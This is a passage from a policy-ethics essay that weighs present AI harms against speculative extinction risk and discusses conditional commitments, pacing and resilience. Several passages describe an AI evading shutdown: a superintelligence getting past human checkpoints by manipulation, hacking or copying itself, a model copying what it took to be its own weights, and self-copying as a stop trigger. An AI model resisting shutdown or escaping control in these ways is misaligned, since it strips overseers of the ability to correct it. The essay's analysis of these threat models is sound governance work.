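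Roache also pointed out that people often make great efforts when success is unlikely. If a child is trapped in a cave, rescuers go in even if they probably won't find the child alive. King and colleagues change the story so that several children are trapped in different caves and there are too few rescuers. It is then reasonable to start where the chance of success is highest. That seems right when each cave holds one child, but if one held a thousand, the rescuers might reasonably go there first despite worse odds. The example shows that probability matters when effort is scarce, but not that it should outweigh the size of the loss.

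Roache's other example was bacteria that resist every antibiotic, which had not yet appeared but were plainly worth preparing for. King and colleagues answer that resistance was already killing people. They cite a report that one resistant bacterium, MRSA, had raised mortality by 33 per cent during two recent influenza seasons. An alternative to antibiotics would therefore help existing patients as well as future ones. They concede that preparing would be right even without this present benefit, and Roache accepted that some possibilities are too unlikely to be worth anyone's time. They still disagree about where to start. King and colleagues would start with present problems and make exceptions for severe and credible future ones, while Roache would start by asking what is most valuable.

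Looking ahead can be useful even when the forecast is wrong. In 1999, Francis Collins, who led the American side of the Human Genome Project, described a hypothetical patient in 2010 whose doctor would use a battery of genetic tests to choose preventive drugs. Medicine did not reach that point by 2010. But the project had set aside 5 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, including how employers and health insurers might use genetic information, and King and colleagues credit this work with helping to produce appropriate guidelines and laws. The answers were useful despite the delay because the questions were narrow and close to the science.

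### Judging a future nobody can picture

Nordmann also argued that some questions about the far future are unintelligible because people judge what is better or worse from within the lives and societies they know. He sees no standpoint from which to judge whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and wonders whether many such people would start fighting one another. Those who try to imagine improved human beings usually focus on something measurable, such as a longer life or faster thinking, and lose sight of the whole person.

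He thinks an ethicist who asks what the future will bring has no good basis for judging it. Judging later people by an unchanging human nature assumes that there is one. Judging them by today's standards seems arbitrary if those standards will have changed, and deciding for them what is good for them is paternalistic. He would rather ask why anyone should accept a particular promise about technology now.

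This argument has some force against Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives, because many of them would be lived by minds running on computers, and nobody knows what such lives would be like or whether they would be worth living. The argument has much less force against the central fear about AI, which is that it could kill people or take away all their say in how they live. People alive today can judge by their own standards that either would be bad, without understanding a superintelligence.

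Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, argues that speculation has a place in thinking about new technology as long as its users make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and don't mistake it for applied ethics. He calls this work explorative philosophy. It can examine what a vision of the future means, what it reveals about how people see themselves and how much anyone could know about it. Nordmann would accept much of this, since he is happy for philosophers to use far-fetched scenarios as long as they don't believe them. On Grunwald's view, a story about superintelligence may raise a question worth investigating, but a government would need a different kind of evidence before passing a law.

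### The argument moves to AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the experts' statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One of the fullest replies, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, came that July from three academics in Montreal and a vice-president of Google. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that extinction from AI should not be a global priority, because governments pass only a certain number of laws each year and academics cannot study every danger at once, though they did not want research on the subject to stop. An asteroid could also wipe out humanity, they pointed out, but societies spend relatively little on preventing that because problems such as climate change are more pressing.

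They thought AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive until machines could do everything from mining metals to building data centres. Each step towards full automation would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that a superintelligence might get past the later checkpoints. It could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into computer networks, or copy itself widely before anybody tried to switch it off. They see more promise in stopping before anyone builds such a system. But developers would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that campaigners proposed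 in 2023. Much of this reply follows from defining superintelligence as better than people at almost everything, including persuasion and planning. A much less capable system might still be dangerous, but the checkpoints would be more likely to work.

Richards and colleagues also wrote that prioritising existential risk may impair efforts to reduce known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention can't fully explain this difference, because an hour spent on biased software is also an hour not spent on preventing loss of control. They must also claim that work on present harms makes the distant catastrophe less likely. They give some grounds for this claim. For instance, teaching people to recognise manipulation by today's AI-assisted scammers might also help against a more capable manipulator.

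Swoboda and colleagues examine a more general version of this argument: that AI is dangerous only in combination with human weaknesses such as carelessness and greed, so reducing those weaknesses would address present and future dangers together. They agree that this would reduce many serious risks, but doubt whether anyone can tell which weaknesses matter most without also studying the extreme scenarios.

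Some measures against future dangers could worsen present problems. Limiting the open release of AI models could make it harder for a dangerous system to spread, but Richards and colleagues warned that it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. They also asked why anyone who took extinction seriously would not want to stop all AI research, and expected most researchers to recoil from the idea. Sanders and Casar have since proposed a pause on advanced AI, so not everyone rejects it.

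### The harms already here

The harms that concern these critics include mass surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions, damage to workers' livelihoods and the concentration of wealth and power. One of the best-documented cases comes from American health care. In 2019, the physician Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues reported in *Science* on a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals and insurers choose patients for extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict each patient's costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those it selected for extra help, and the researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5 per cent without the bias.

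The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to change what the algorithm predicted, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The cause of this bias is known, the people affected can be counted and a remedy has been tested, none of which is true of superintelligence. The fault was also a simple case of misalignment, because cost was used as a proxy for illness, just as points had been used as a proxy for winning the boat race.

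In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) proposes ranking risks by the evidence for them. He separates documented harms from speculative ones and argues that governments should deal with the documented ones.

| Risk | Level | State of the evidence | How tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of jobs | Observable | Documented | High |
| Amplified bias | Observable | Measured | Medium |
| Concentration of power | Observable | Quantified | Low |
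| Misaligned superintelligence | Speculative | Hypothetical | Near zero |
| AI that repeatedly improves itself | Speculative | Unobserved | Currently intractable |

The ranking is a useful reminder of where the evidence is, but its levels are less distinct than they appear. Under loss of jobs, El Louadi cites more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is a forecast rather than a count of people out of work. He treats the difficulty of aligning today's models as observable and the misalignment of superintelligence as speculative, although these may be the same problem at different levels of capability. He also relies on the fact that, up to November 2025, no AI system had kept improving itself without human direction. He acknowledges that this cannot rule out a later acceleration, and it is less reassuring given METR's finding a year later that research-related capabilities were improving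 rapidly.

Ranking by evidence also leaves out how large a harm would be. A government that followed the table strictly would put a well-measured nuisance ahead of a plausible disaster. The ranking works better for choosing between harms of similar size.

### Who gains from talk of extinction?

In 2009, Nordmann and Rip observed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical discussion of it. Serious debate about a technology's consequences is good publicity because it suggests that the technology will work.

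Critics of AI companies make a similar charge, and Swoboda and colleagues collect several versions. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another and allows a small group of executives to dominate the debate about regulation. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru called such talk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. Thorstad has argued that it lets companies appear responsible and draws attention away from the harm they cause. El Louadi adds that firms that pass themselves off as the only credible guardians of safety may escape privacy and competition law.

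Swoboda and colleagues test the charge by asking whether each alleged effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether the effect distracts anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives have great influence over policy, as they have had in other industries, but tobacco and energy companies used that influence to play risks down. Frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, and whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about danger. They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported.

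California's bill SB 1047 would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis and colleagues cite it as a sign that speculative threats had begun to shape legislation. But Swoboda and colleagues stress that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly out of concern for the state's AI companies, and signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes. The bill took up legislators' time, but it evidently didn't prevent them from passing laws about present harms.

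People on both sides of this dispute have interests in its outcome. The philosophical paper has a co-author who works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, and one of the essayists who called the risk an illusion works at Google. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also wanted the debate to focus on current problems. A motive may explain why somebody makes a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Motives matter more in judging proposed remedies, so one can believe a company's warning of catastrophe and still refuse its request to regulate itself.

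### Unreal, or only distracting?

Critics often say both that the danger is unreal and that talking about it is a distraction. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the idea that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely and said it takes the focus away from "things that are really important right now".

The claim that AI could not plausibly cause extinction needs different evidence from the claim that talk of extinction draws effort away from present problems. If the first claim were true, work on preventing extinction would be wasted even if it took nothing from any other cause. The philosophy paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the danger make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. Even if the danger is real, talk of it could draw effort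 away from people who need help now, and society would have to decide how much of that to accept.

Critics who say that talk of highly autonomous AI distracts from present concerns have to show what it displaced. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the worry as a loss of talent, funding and attention that harms marginalised communities most. All of these are limited, but the people and money now devoted to extinction risk might otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI. Experiments on individuals have found no such displacement, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), though institutions may behave differently.

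### After part of the technology has arrived

When Nordmann wrote, the devices he mocked did not exist even in crude form, but some of what people fear from AI now exists. Today's AI agents partly fulfill his example of machine agency, yet it still doesn't follow that a machine should be treated as a criminal. A court could instead hold the developer or the user responsible for what an agent does. His warning about foreshortened conditionals therefore applies even when the "if" has come true, because the "then" needs its own argument.

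Nordmann also suggested judging whether an extrapolation is reasonable by checking whether it is used to justify research that somebody is already funding. Superintelligence passes this test because companies now raise money by promising to build it. That is a reason to scrutinise the promise, not to believe it. Nordmann and Rip complained that hardly anyone had a reason to hold people to their predictions, and they wanted public discussion of the quality of promises. The same standard should apply to a company that promises to cure disease and to a campaigner who predicts extinction by a certain date.

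Recent work on the ethics of technology tries to fit the method to the case. *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, for example, argues that the choice of method should depend on how mature the technology is. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes a boundary, which it calls the technological horizon, around the futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know about existing AI and institutions. Researchers need not predict which of these futures will happen. AI agents might remain unreliable, match a competent computer user or far surpass one. In each case, researchers can ask which of the agents' features would make harm more likely and change the design.

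The essay's main evidence that this works is algorithmic discrimination. Researchers warned early that careless use of machine learning would disadvantage minorities, and the essay credits them with keeping the harm smaller than many had feared. Nobody can know what would have happened without the warnings, and the health-care algorithm was already in wide use when Obermeyer's team found its bias. Still, the example makes the line between present and speculative concerns less clear, because some of today's best-documented harms were once predictions.

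Within the horizon, it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the subject as incredible, because engineers can study and correct an agent that ignores its instructions. Beyond the horizon, Nordmann's objections keep most of their force against detailed claims about how a superintelligence would behave or what society would be like centuries after its arrival. The essay leaves open which side of the horizon truly transformative AI falls on. Nordmann's point about scarcity holds on both sides, because researchers who study today's agents also have to choose which failures to work on first.

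## The case for measures that do not force a choice

Scarce time and money force a choice between present and future dangers only where the two require different work. Some people therefore look for measures that help with both. Others would delay the most expensive steps until there is better evidence, but decide now what that evidence would be. Still others want to make society better at withstanding shocks in general, whatever AI turns out to be capable of.

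### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reason

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and thought they were having the wrong dispute. He preferred to distinguish people who develop AI for its intellectual interest from people who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who cared about AI's social effects would then be allies. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, likewise argued that problems such as privacy and biased algorithms are connected to the risks of superhuman AI, so researchers who study one have good reasons to take the other seriously.

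The usual labels are part of the trouble because they combine several questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers use "near-term" and "long-term" to describe how advanced an AI system is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they would be. These properties don't always go together. A biased algorithm in use today is a near-term system, but its impact would be long-term if it widened inequality in ways that nobody could later reverse. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting such problems because they fit neither label.

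Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought the labels led opponents to misread each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey that suggested experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was close. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the risk was important and feasible now.

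Better labels would not end that disagreement, but people may be able to act without ending it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. They recommend it when a disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and a shared practical problem is urgent, and they credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. The idea resembles John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with conflicting moral doctrines converge on the same principles of justice. But Stix and Maas want agreement on particular policies, and only as a stopgap.

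For example, someone who worries about the next election and someone who worries about how a society would reason during an AI emergency can support the same rules against AI-generated falsehoods. Limits on surveillance and covert manipulation could also appeal to both, because they protect people's independence now and make it harder for one generation to use AI to impose its values on all later ones.

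Stix and Maas expect experts to have more influence if they present a united front. They point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA, and to the scientists whose work against missile defences helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They also warn of what happened in nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature. The treaty is a weaker precedent than it looks, because those scientists shared a theory of nuclear deterrence as well as a policy. People who disagree about superintelligence would have to cooperate without a comparable shared theory.

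### Three measures that could serve both

If companies had to report incidents in which an AI system caused harm or ignored its instructions, officials would get the systematic data on scams and blackmail that they now lack. They would also see the small failures that Rohin Shah hopes people will learn from before large ones occur. Testing by outsiders also serves both purposes. Obermeyer's team found the bias in the health-care algorithm by examining someone else's product, and an evaluator with access to a new model could also check whether it resisted correction. Research into how models reach their outputs might one day show why a bank's system refused a loan and whether an agent had learned a goal that its developers did not intend.

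Some of these measures already have support from industry. In its June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the developer Anthropic proposed that companies working on the most advanced models publish summaries of their tests, report regularly on risk and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

Whether a measure serves both camps depends on its details. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside tests of advanced models. The tests would cover risks related to biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). They would not reveal that a hospital's algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs, so a campaigner against biased algorithms could support "outside testing" and get nothing from the resulting law.

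Stix and Maas foresaw this problem and warned that a careless agreement may settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which everyone can endorse because it requires nothing of them. They would prefer agreement on something like a certification scheme with named tests. But naming the tests also means deciding which to run first, so people would still have to choose where to spend scarce effort, though on a smaller scale.

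How federal law affects state law matters for the same reason. A federal law on extreme risks that overrode state laws could leave people less protected from ordinary harms. Anthropic's June framework would have let states continue to regulate child safety and consumer protection. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei now goes further. He wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

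Stix and Maas admit two other weaknesses. Perhaps nobody will know when such an agreement will break down, because its members have never examined where their reasons diverge. If they had kept arguing, they might also have found a policy that both sides liked better.

### Promises that depend on evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI capabilities as advancing quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. This creates an "evidence dilemma" over whether to act early or wait. One response is a conditional commitment, a promise made now to take a specific burdensome measure if a specific sign of danger appears.

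Such a promise needs a *trigger*, a *test* and a *response*. Suppose a company promises to stop training larger models if one of its systems can copy itself to outside computers and evade attempts to shut it down. The trigger is that ability. The test specifies who will look for it, how, and how often. The response is to stop training, and a complete promise would also include the conditions for resuming.

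Two people who disagree about the danger can both accept this promise. Suppose that stopping would cost $10 billion. Someone who puts the chance of the trigger at 1 per cent expects the promise to cost $100 million, which may be a reasonable price for reassuring everyone else. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent expects a cost of $5 billion but thinks that stopping would be well worth it if the trigger occurred. They have to agree that the trigger would be a good reason to stop, but not on how likely it is.

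*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023) explains why Anthropic adopted a policy of tying its safeguards to what its models could do. Amodei said that the general improvement in AI was predictable, but that it was very hard to predict when a particular ability would appear. A company can commit to safeguards tied to an ability without forecasting when that ability will appear.

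By September 2026, Amodei thought safeguards alone were not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should also slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Besides the outside tests, companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a major new model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with almost the same access as employees. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

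The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Companies already use models to write code and filter data, but Amodei fears a model that builds its successor, which builds another, without people intervening or understanding what is happening. He suggests that a much more capable model should not help develop future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a period that a government agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

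These measures depend on evidence to different degrees, as the table shows.

| Measure | Trigger | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government power to block a model | Unacceptable risk to the public | Assessment by officials, drawing on outside tests | Block its release, training or internal use |
| Waiting period in law | Significantly greater capabilities | Comparison with earlier models | No use in improving future models, at first for 60 to 90 days |
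| Anthropic's own waiting period | A model that advances the frontier | Anthropic's assessment | No such use for 14 days |
| Anthropic's promise to stop | Belief that AI cannot be built safely | Anthropic's judgement | Stop development |

Only the power to block a model fully fits the pattern of a public commitment triggered by a sign of danger. The waiting periods apply to every sufficiently advanced model, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it, so they are closer to an ordinary precaution. The promise to stop is conditional, but outsiders could not tell whether its condition had been met.

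### When the sign comes too late

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against a popular form of conditional commitment, in which a company must persuade outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development if it fails to persuade them. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected.

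Danger can also arise before the company reaches the point where it promised to stop. If its security is poor, someone could steal a nearly finished model, or the methods for making it, and ignore the promise. Rivals may also doubt a promise to stop later, while slowing down now shows them that the company is willing to make the sacrifice. If the trigger comes unexpectedly, governments may have too little time to negotiate with one another.

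Westover's other main objection is that auditors would be under pressure to approve. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed to continue. He expects dangerous development to go on "with a stamp of approval". This is a prediction, and an auditor with firm legal powers might do better. But a developer clearly has most reason to rewrite the trigger when its model becomes most valuable, because that is when the response becomes most expensive.

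Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He says no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company's defection could endanger the public. A law with outside testers would be harder to rewrite than a company's promise, although a legislature could still rewrite it.

A government could also set the trigger earlier, or require a halt unless the company proves that its model is safe. Both changes would make a late response less likely, but they would cause more false alarms. The promise appeals to both sides partly because it requires nothing yet, and either change would weaken that appeal. In the earlier example, the sceptic expected to pay $100 million because the trigger was unlikely. If an earlier trigger had a 20 per cent chance of being met, the expected cost would be $2 billion, and the sceptic might no longer agree.

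Writing down the trigger in advance is still better than leaving it vague. Westover thinks there is already enough evidence against developing AI at full speed, and cites recent security failures, including one in which researchers got inside Anthropic's systems. Amodei believes the same industry can build AI safely. They never agreed on a warning sign, so neither can accuse the other of ignoring one.

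### Preparing for shocks in general

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they object that both utopian and dystopian visions treat AI as a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity. They call AI "normal" because they think people and institutions can shape its effects, and they count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal too.

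Kapoor and Narayanan developed the position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, while announcing a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on what AI can do.

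Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic may answer that AI can speed up drug discovery but not clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but think the sceptic should also ask whether regulators could make them faster without making them less safe. They criticise both people who treat existing institutions as fixed and people who assume that superintelligence would remove every obstacle. They place AI company leaders and some of the industry's strongest critics in the second group.

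Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a wide range of defences rather than relying mainly on aligning every model or keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. For example, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is better prepared for an attack by a criminal, a criminal using AI, or an AI agent that nobody controls, and it can prepare this way without knowing which is most likely.

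This makes resilience attractive to people who distrust estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Stix and Maas cite Baum's similar point that preparing for long-term catastrophes often brings near-term benefits. Resilience work is also needed now. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than its operators can guard against the risks.

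The claim that resilience is neglected may not hold for long. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500 per cent in a year. A term this popular can be applied to almost any project, a weakness that Stix and Maas also saw in "responsible AI".

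Resilience also assumes that enough will survive a shock for people to recover. Bostrom's objection to learning from accidents applies here, because people could not try again after an existential catastrophe. Strong defences might still prevent such a catastrophe by stopping a smaller failure from spreading. But an AI system that planned better than people could look for ways around those defences, and a backup built to withstand a storm or an ordinary criminal might not withstand an opponent that had studied it.

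Much therefore depends on whether the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe would slow such a system down. When they first tested leading AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This supports the group's view that AI is much weaker where success is hard to check. The group plans to repeat the tests with better models, and a different result would weaken the case for expecting a gradual transition.

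### What happens when someone has to lose

Slowing AI development is a harder case for all of these approaches because people disagree about the measure itself, as well as the reasons for it. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, slowing AI would mean that some people who are ill today die waiting for a cure. Concern for people alive now, usually a reason to give speculative fears less weight, would then be a reason not to slow down, although slowing down might also spare them some of AI's harms.

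Many people in the industry have nonetheless endorsed "pacing", which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed. But they agree on less than the shared word suggests. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls the consensus fragile and complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can buy valuable time, but they object to treating it as society's main defence.

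The waiting period is the most concrete compromise, but the forecasters who have modelled it expect it to achieve little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay would be short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly behind. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both results come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent, but both delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk.

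Anthropic has also put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Lifland's modelling suggests this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research will continue, though he thinks the estimate is slightly low. The company may use the time well, but a measure can be easy for everyone to accept because it changes so little.

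People could still support a larger slowdown for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but does not want AI companies to regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone who worries about corporate power and someone who worries about extinction could therefore both support a speed limit that public officials set and enforce. They would disagree if the limit protected the leading companies from competitors, or if it lasted long after those companies' power had been curbed.

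People who want a complete stop will not be satisfied with a moderate limit. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping the car. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that the harm from too much regulation would be minuscule compared with the harm from too little, and that a society that stopped would be unlikely to wait very long before restarting. Leicht thinks that halting progress could be a blunder if it later resumed in worse conditions. If Grace is right about the stakes, compromising with people who want to go faster is a mistake.

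A conditional commitment would postpone this disagreement until the trigger was met, but in the meantime it would favour those who want to continue. Building resilience is compatible with any pace of AI development, and defenders could make good use of extra time, but even with stronger hospitals and power grids, a legislature would still have to decide how fast AI should advance.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes three things that help people develop advanced AI safely: progress in making it safe, the ability to judge its risks, and the ability to hold back its capabilities when necessary. Incident reports, outside tests and research on how models work contribute to the first two, and people can support this work without giving up much. Holding back capabilities, however, would impose losses on particular people, including patients waiting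 for better treatments, and agreeing on better tests would not settle whether those people should bear the losses.

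## When a mere possibility is a reason to act

A campaigner who wants to stop AI development because it may end in catastrophe is relying on a mere possibility, and so is a patient who wants it to continue because it may produce a cure. Neither can offer a probability that the other has to accept. Hansson, who named the mere possibility argument, has tried to work out when a mere possibility is enough to justify acting.

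### A pistol that might be loaded

As Hansson sets them out, these arguments have two forms:

- Negative: A can lead to B, and B would be bad, so we should not do A.
- Positive: A can lead to B, and B would be good, so we should do A.

An example of the negative form is "AI may escape human control, so nobody should build it", and an example of the positive form is "AI may cure cancer, so somebody must build it". Anyone who accepts the first argument because of its form alone should also accept the second, but nobody can act on both.

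Some of these arguments are sound. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should put it down, because he gives up only a moment's fun. Now suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to diseased organs, because the devices may turn out to be toxic after years of use. Hansson finds this argument much less persuasive, because the devices may also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

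Sometimes people say that something "can" happen when they have stronger evidence than the word suggests. A smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill might answer that newspapers say the same about eggs, meat and milk. But about half of smokers die prematurely from smoking, so the argument against smoking doesn't rest on a mere possibility. Hansson is interested in cases where nobody can supply such a figure.

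Arguing from mere possibilities is difficult because there is no end to them. Almost any action could start a quarrel that grows into a war, but so could doing nothing. Hansson would leave such possibilities out of a decision unless there is some reason to connect them with one option more than another. Otherwise people tend to consider only the possibilities that someone happens to have raised, or only those that suit their existing views. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson adds that this selection is most likely to be biased when one side has richer or more passionate advocates. Both conditions are present in the AI debate, where companies have money to publicise possible cures and campaigners care intensely about possible catastrophes.

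### Two tests

Hansson's *test of alternative effects* is to check whether the same action could have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. One objection to nanotechnology was that armies might use it to build insect-sized flying robots for attacks. But the same robots could gather intelligence, which might prevent a war if states that know more about one another are less likely to fight. The objector could reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and the defender could reply that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson does not settle the dispute, but applying the test shows what each side was assuming.

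If the two effects matter equally, they cancel out, which removes the reason to stop but doesn't provide a reason to go ahead. The test doesn't require probabilities, and it works even when nobody can tell which effect is more plausible. But it doesn't justify ignoring relevant probabilities when they are available.

To apply the *test of alternative causes*, we check whether an equally bad outcome is just as plausible without the action. Critics of nanotechnology warned of a "nano divide" between people with access to it and people without. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whichever ones received the money instead. The test also applies to hopes. Nanotechnology might provide a cheap way to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology. Until somebody has a credible outline of a solution, the hope is a reason to support research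 in general, but no special reason to fund nanotechnology.

### Five steps, applied to AI

In 2011 he made the two tests part of a five-step procedure: search for possibilities that point in different directions, check them against science, apply the tests, judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, and look for a decision that would be defensible in retrospect. One could apply this procedure to the argument that nobody should develop highly autonomous AI because doing so may lead to a loss of human control.

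**Search.** Developing such AI may also lead to cures for fatal diseases, and may even prevent other catastrophes. *The Price of Precaution*, a 2015 lecture by the Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe, included AI among the technologies that may be necessary for reducing extreme risks, so that halting their development could itself impose an extreme risk. If one developer stops, another may build the system anyway. Any list of such possibilities will be incomplete. Hansson (2010) observed that the inventors of the internet apparently did not foresee its now-familiar abuses.

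**Scientific evaluation.** Scientific evidence sometimes lets us dismiss a frightening possibility. In 1969, some people feared that polywater, a newly reported substance, would convert all the water on Earth into more of itself and end all life. Its supposed properties made little chemical sense, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine may cause autism took more research to dismiss. Hansson explains that studies found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and that nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. Science can't exclude a link with absolute certainty, but it can't exclude a link between autism and eating ice cream and strawberries either, and it is equally possible that the vaccine protects against autism.

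There are specific reasons to think that loss of control is plausible as well as possible. Misalignment could cause it, and laboratory results, such as the model that copied what it took to be its own weights, also support the claim. The hope of cures is plausible too, although clinical trials might delay them. So is the worry about other developers, since several companies are competing to build more capable agents. But these reasons don't give us a reliable probability for any of the three claims.

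The possibility that AI would cure diseases is a weaker counterweight to the possibility of losing control than it first appears, because if losing control killed everyone, the patients would die too. The possibility that AI would prevent extinction from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic, is a closer match. The stakes are the same, so the two possibilities cancel out unless one is more plausible. An opponent of AI can reply that there is more specific evidence for loss of control than for AI preventing another extinction. That may be right, but this reply depends on relative plausibility, while the original argument relied only on the possibility of losing control.

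Whether the argument passes the test of alternative causes depends on who is deciding. If a rival would build the same system anyway, one company's withdrawal does little to make loss of control less plausible, and it might make things worse if the company is more careful than the rival. To justify continuing on these grounds, the company would still have to show that the rival would go ahead and that its own work was not speeding everyone up. For all developers together, the argument passes, because people cannot lose control of a system that nobody builds. A national ban falls in between because it binds only some developers.

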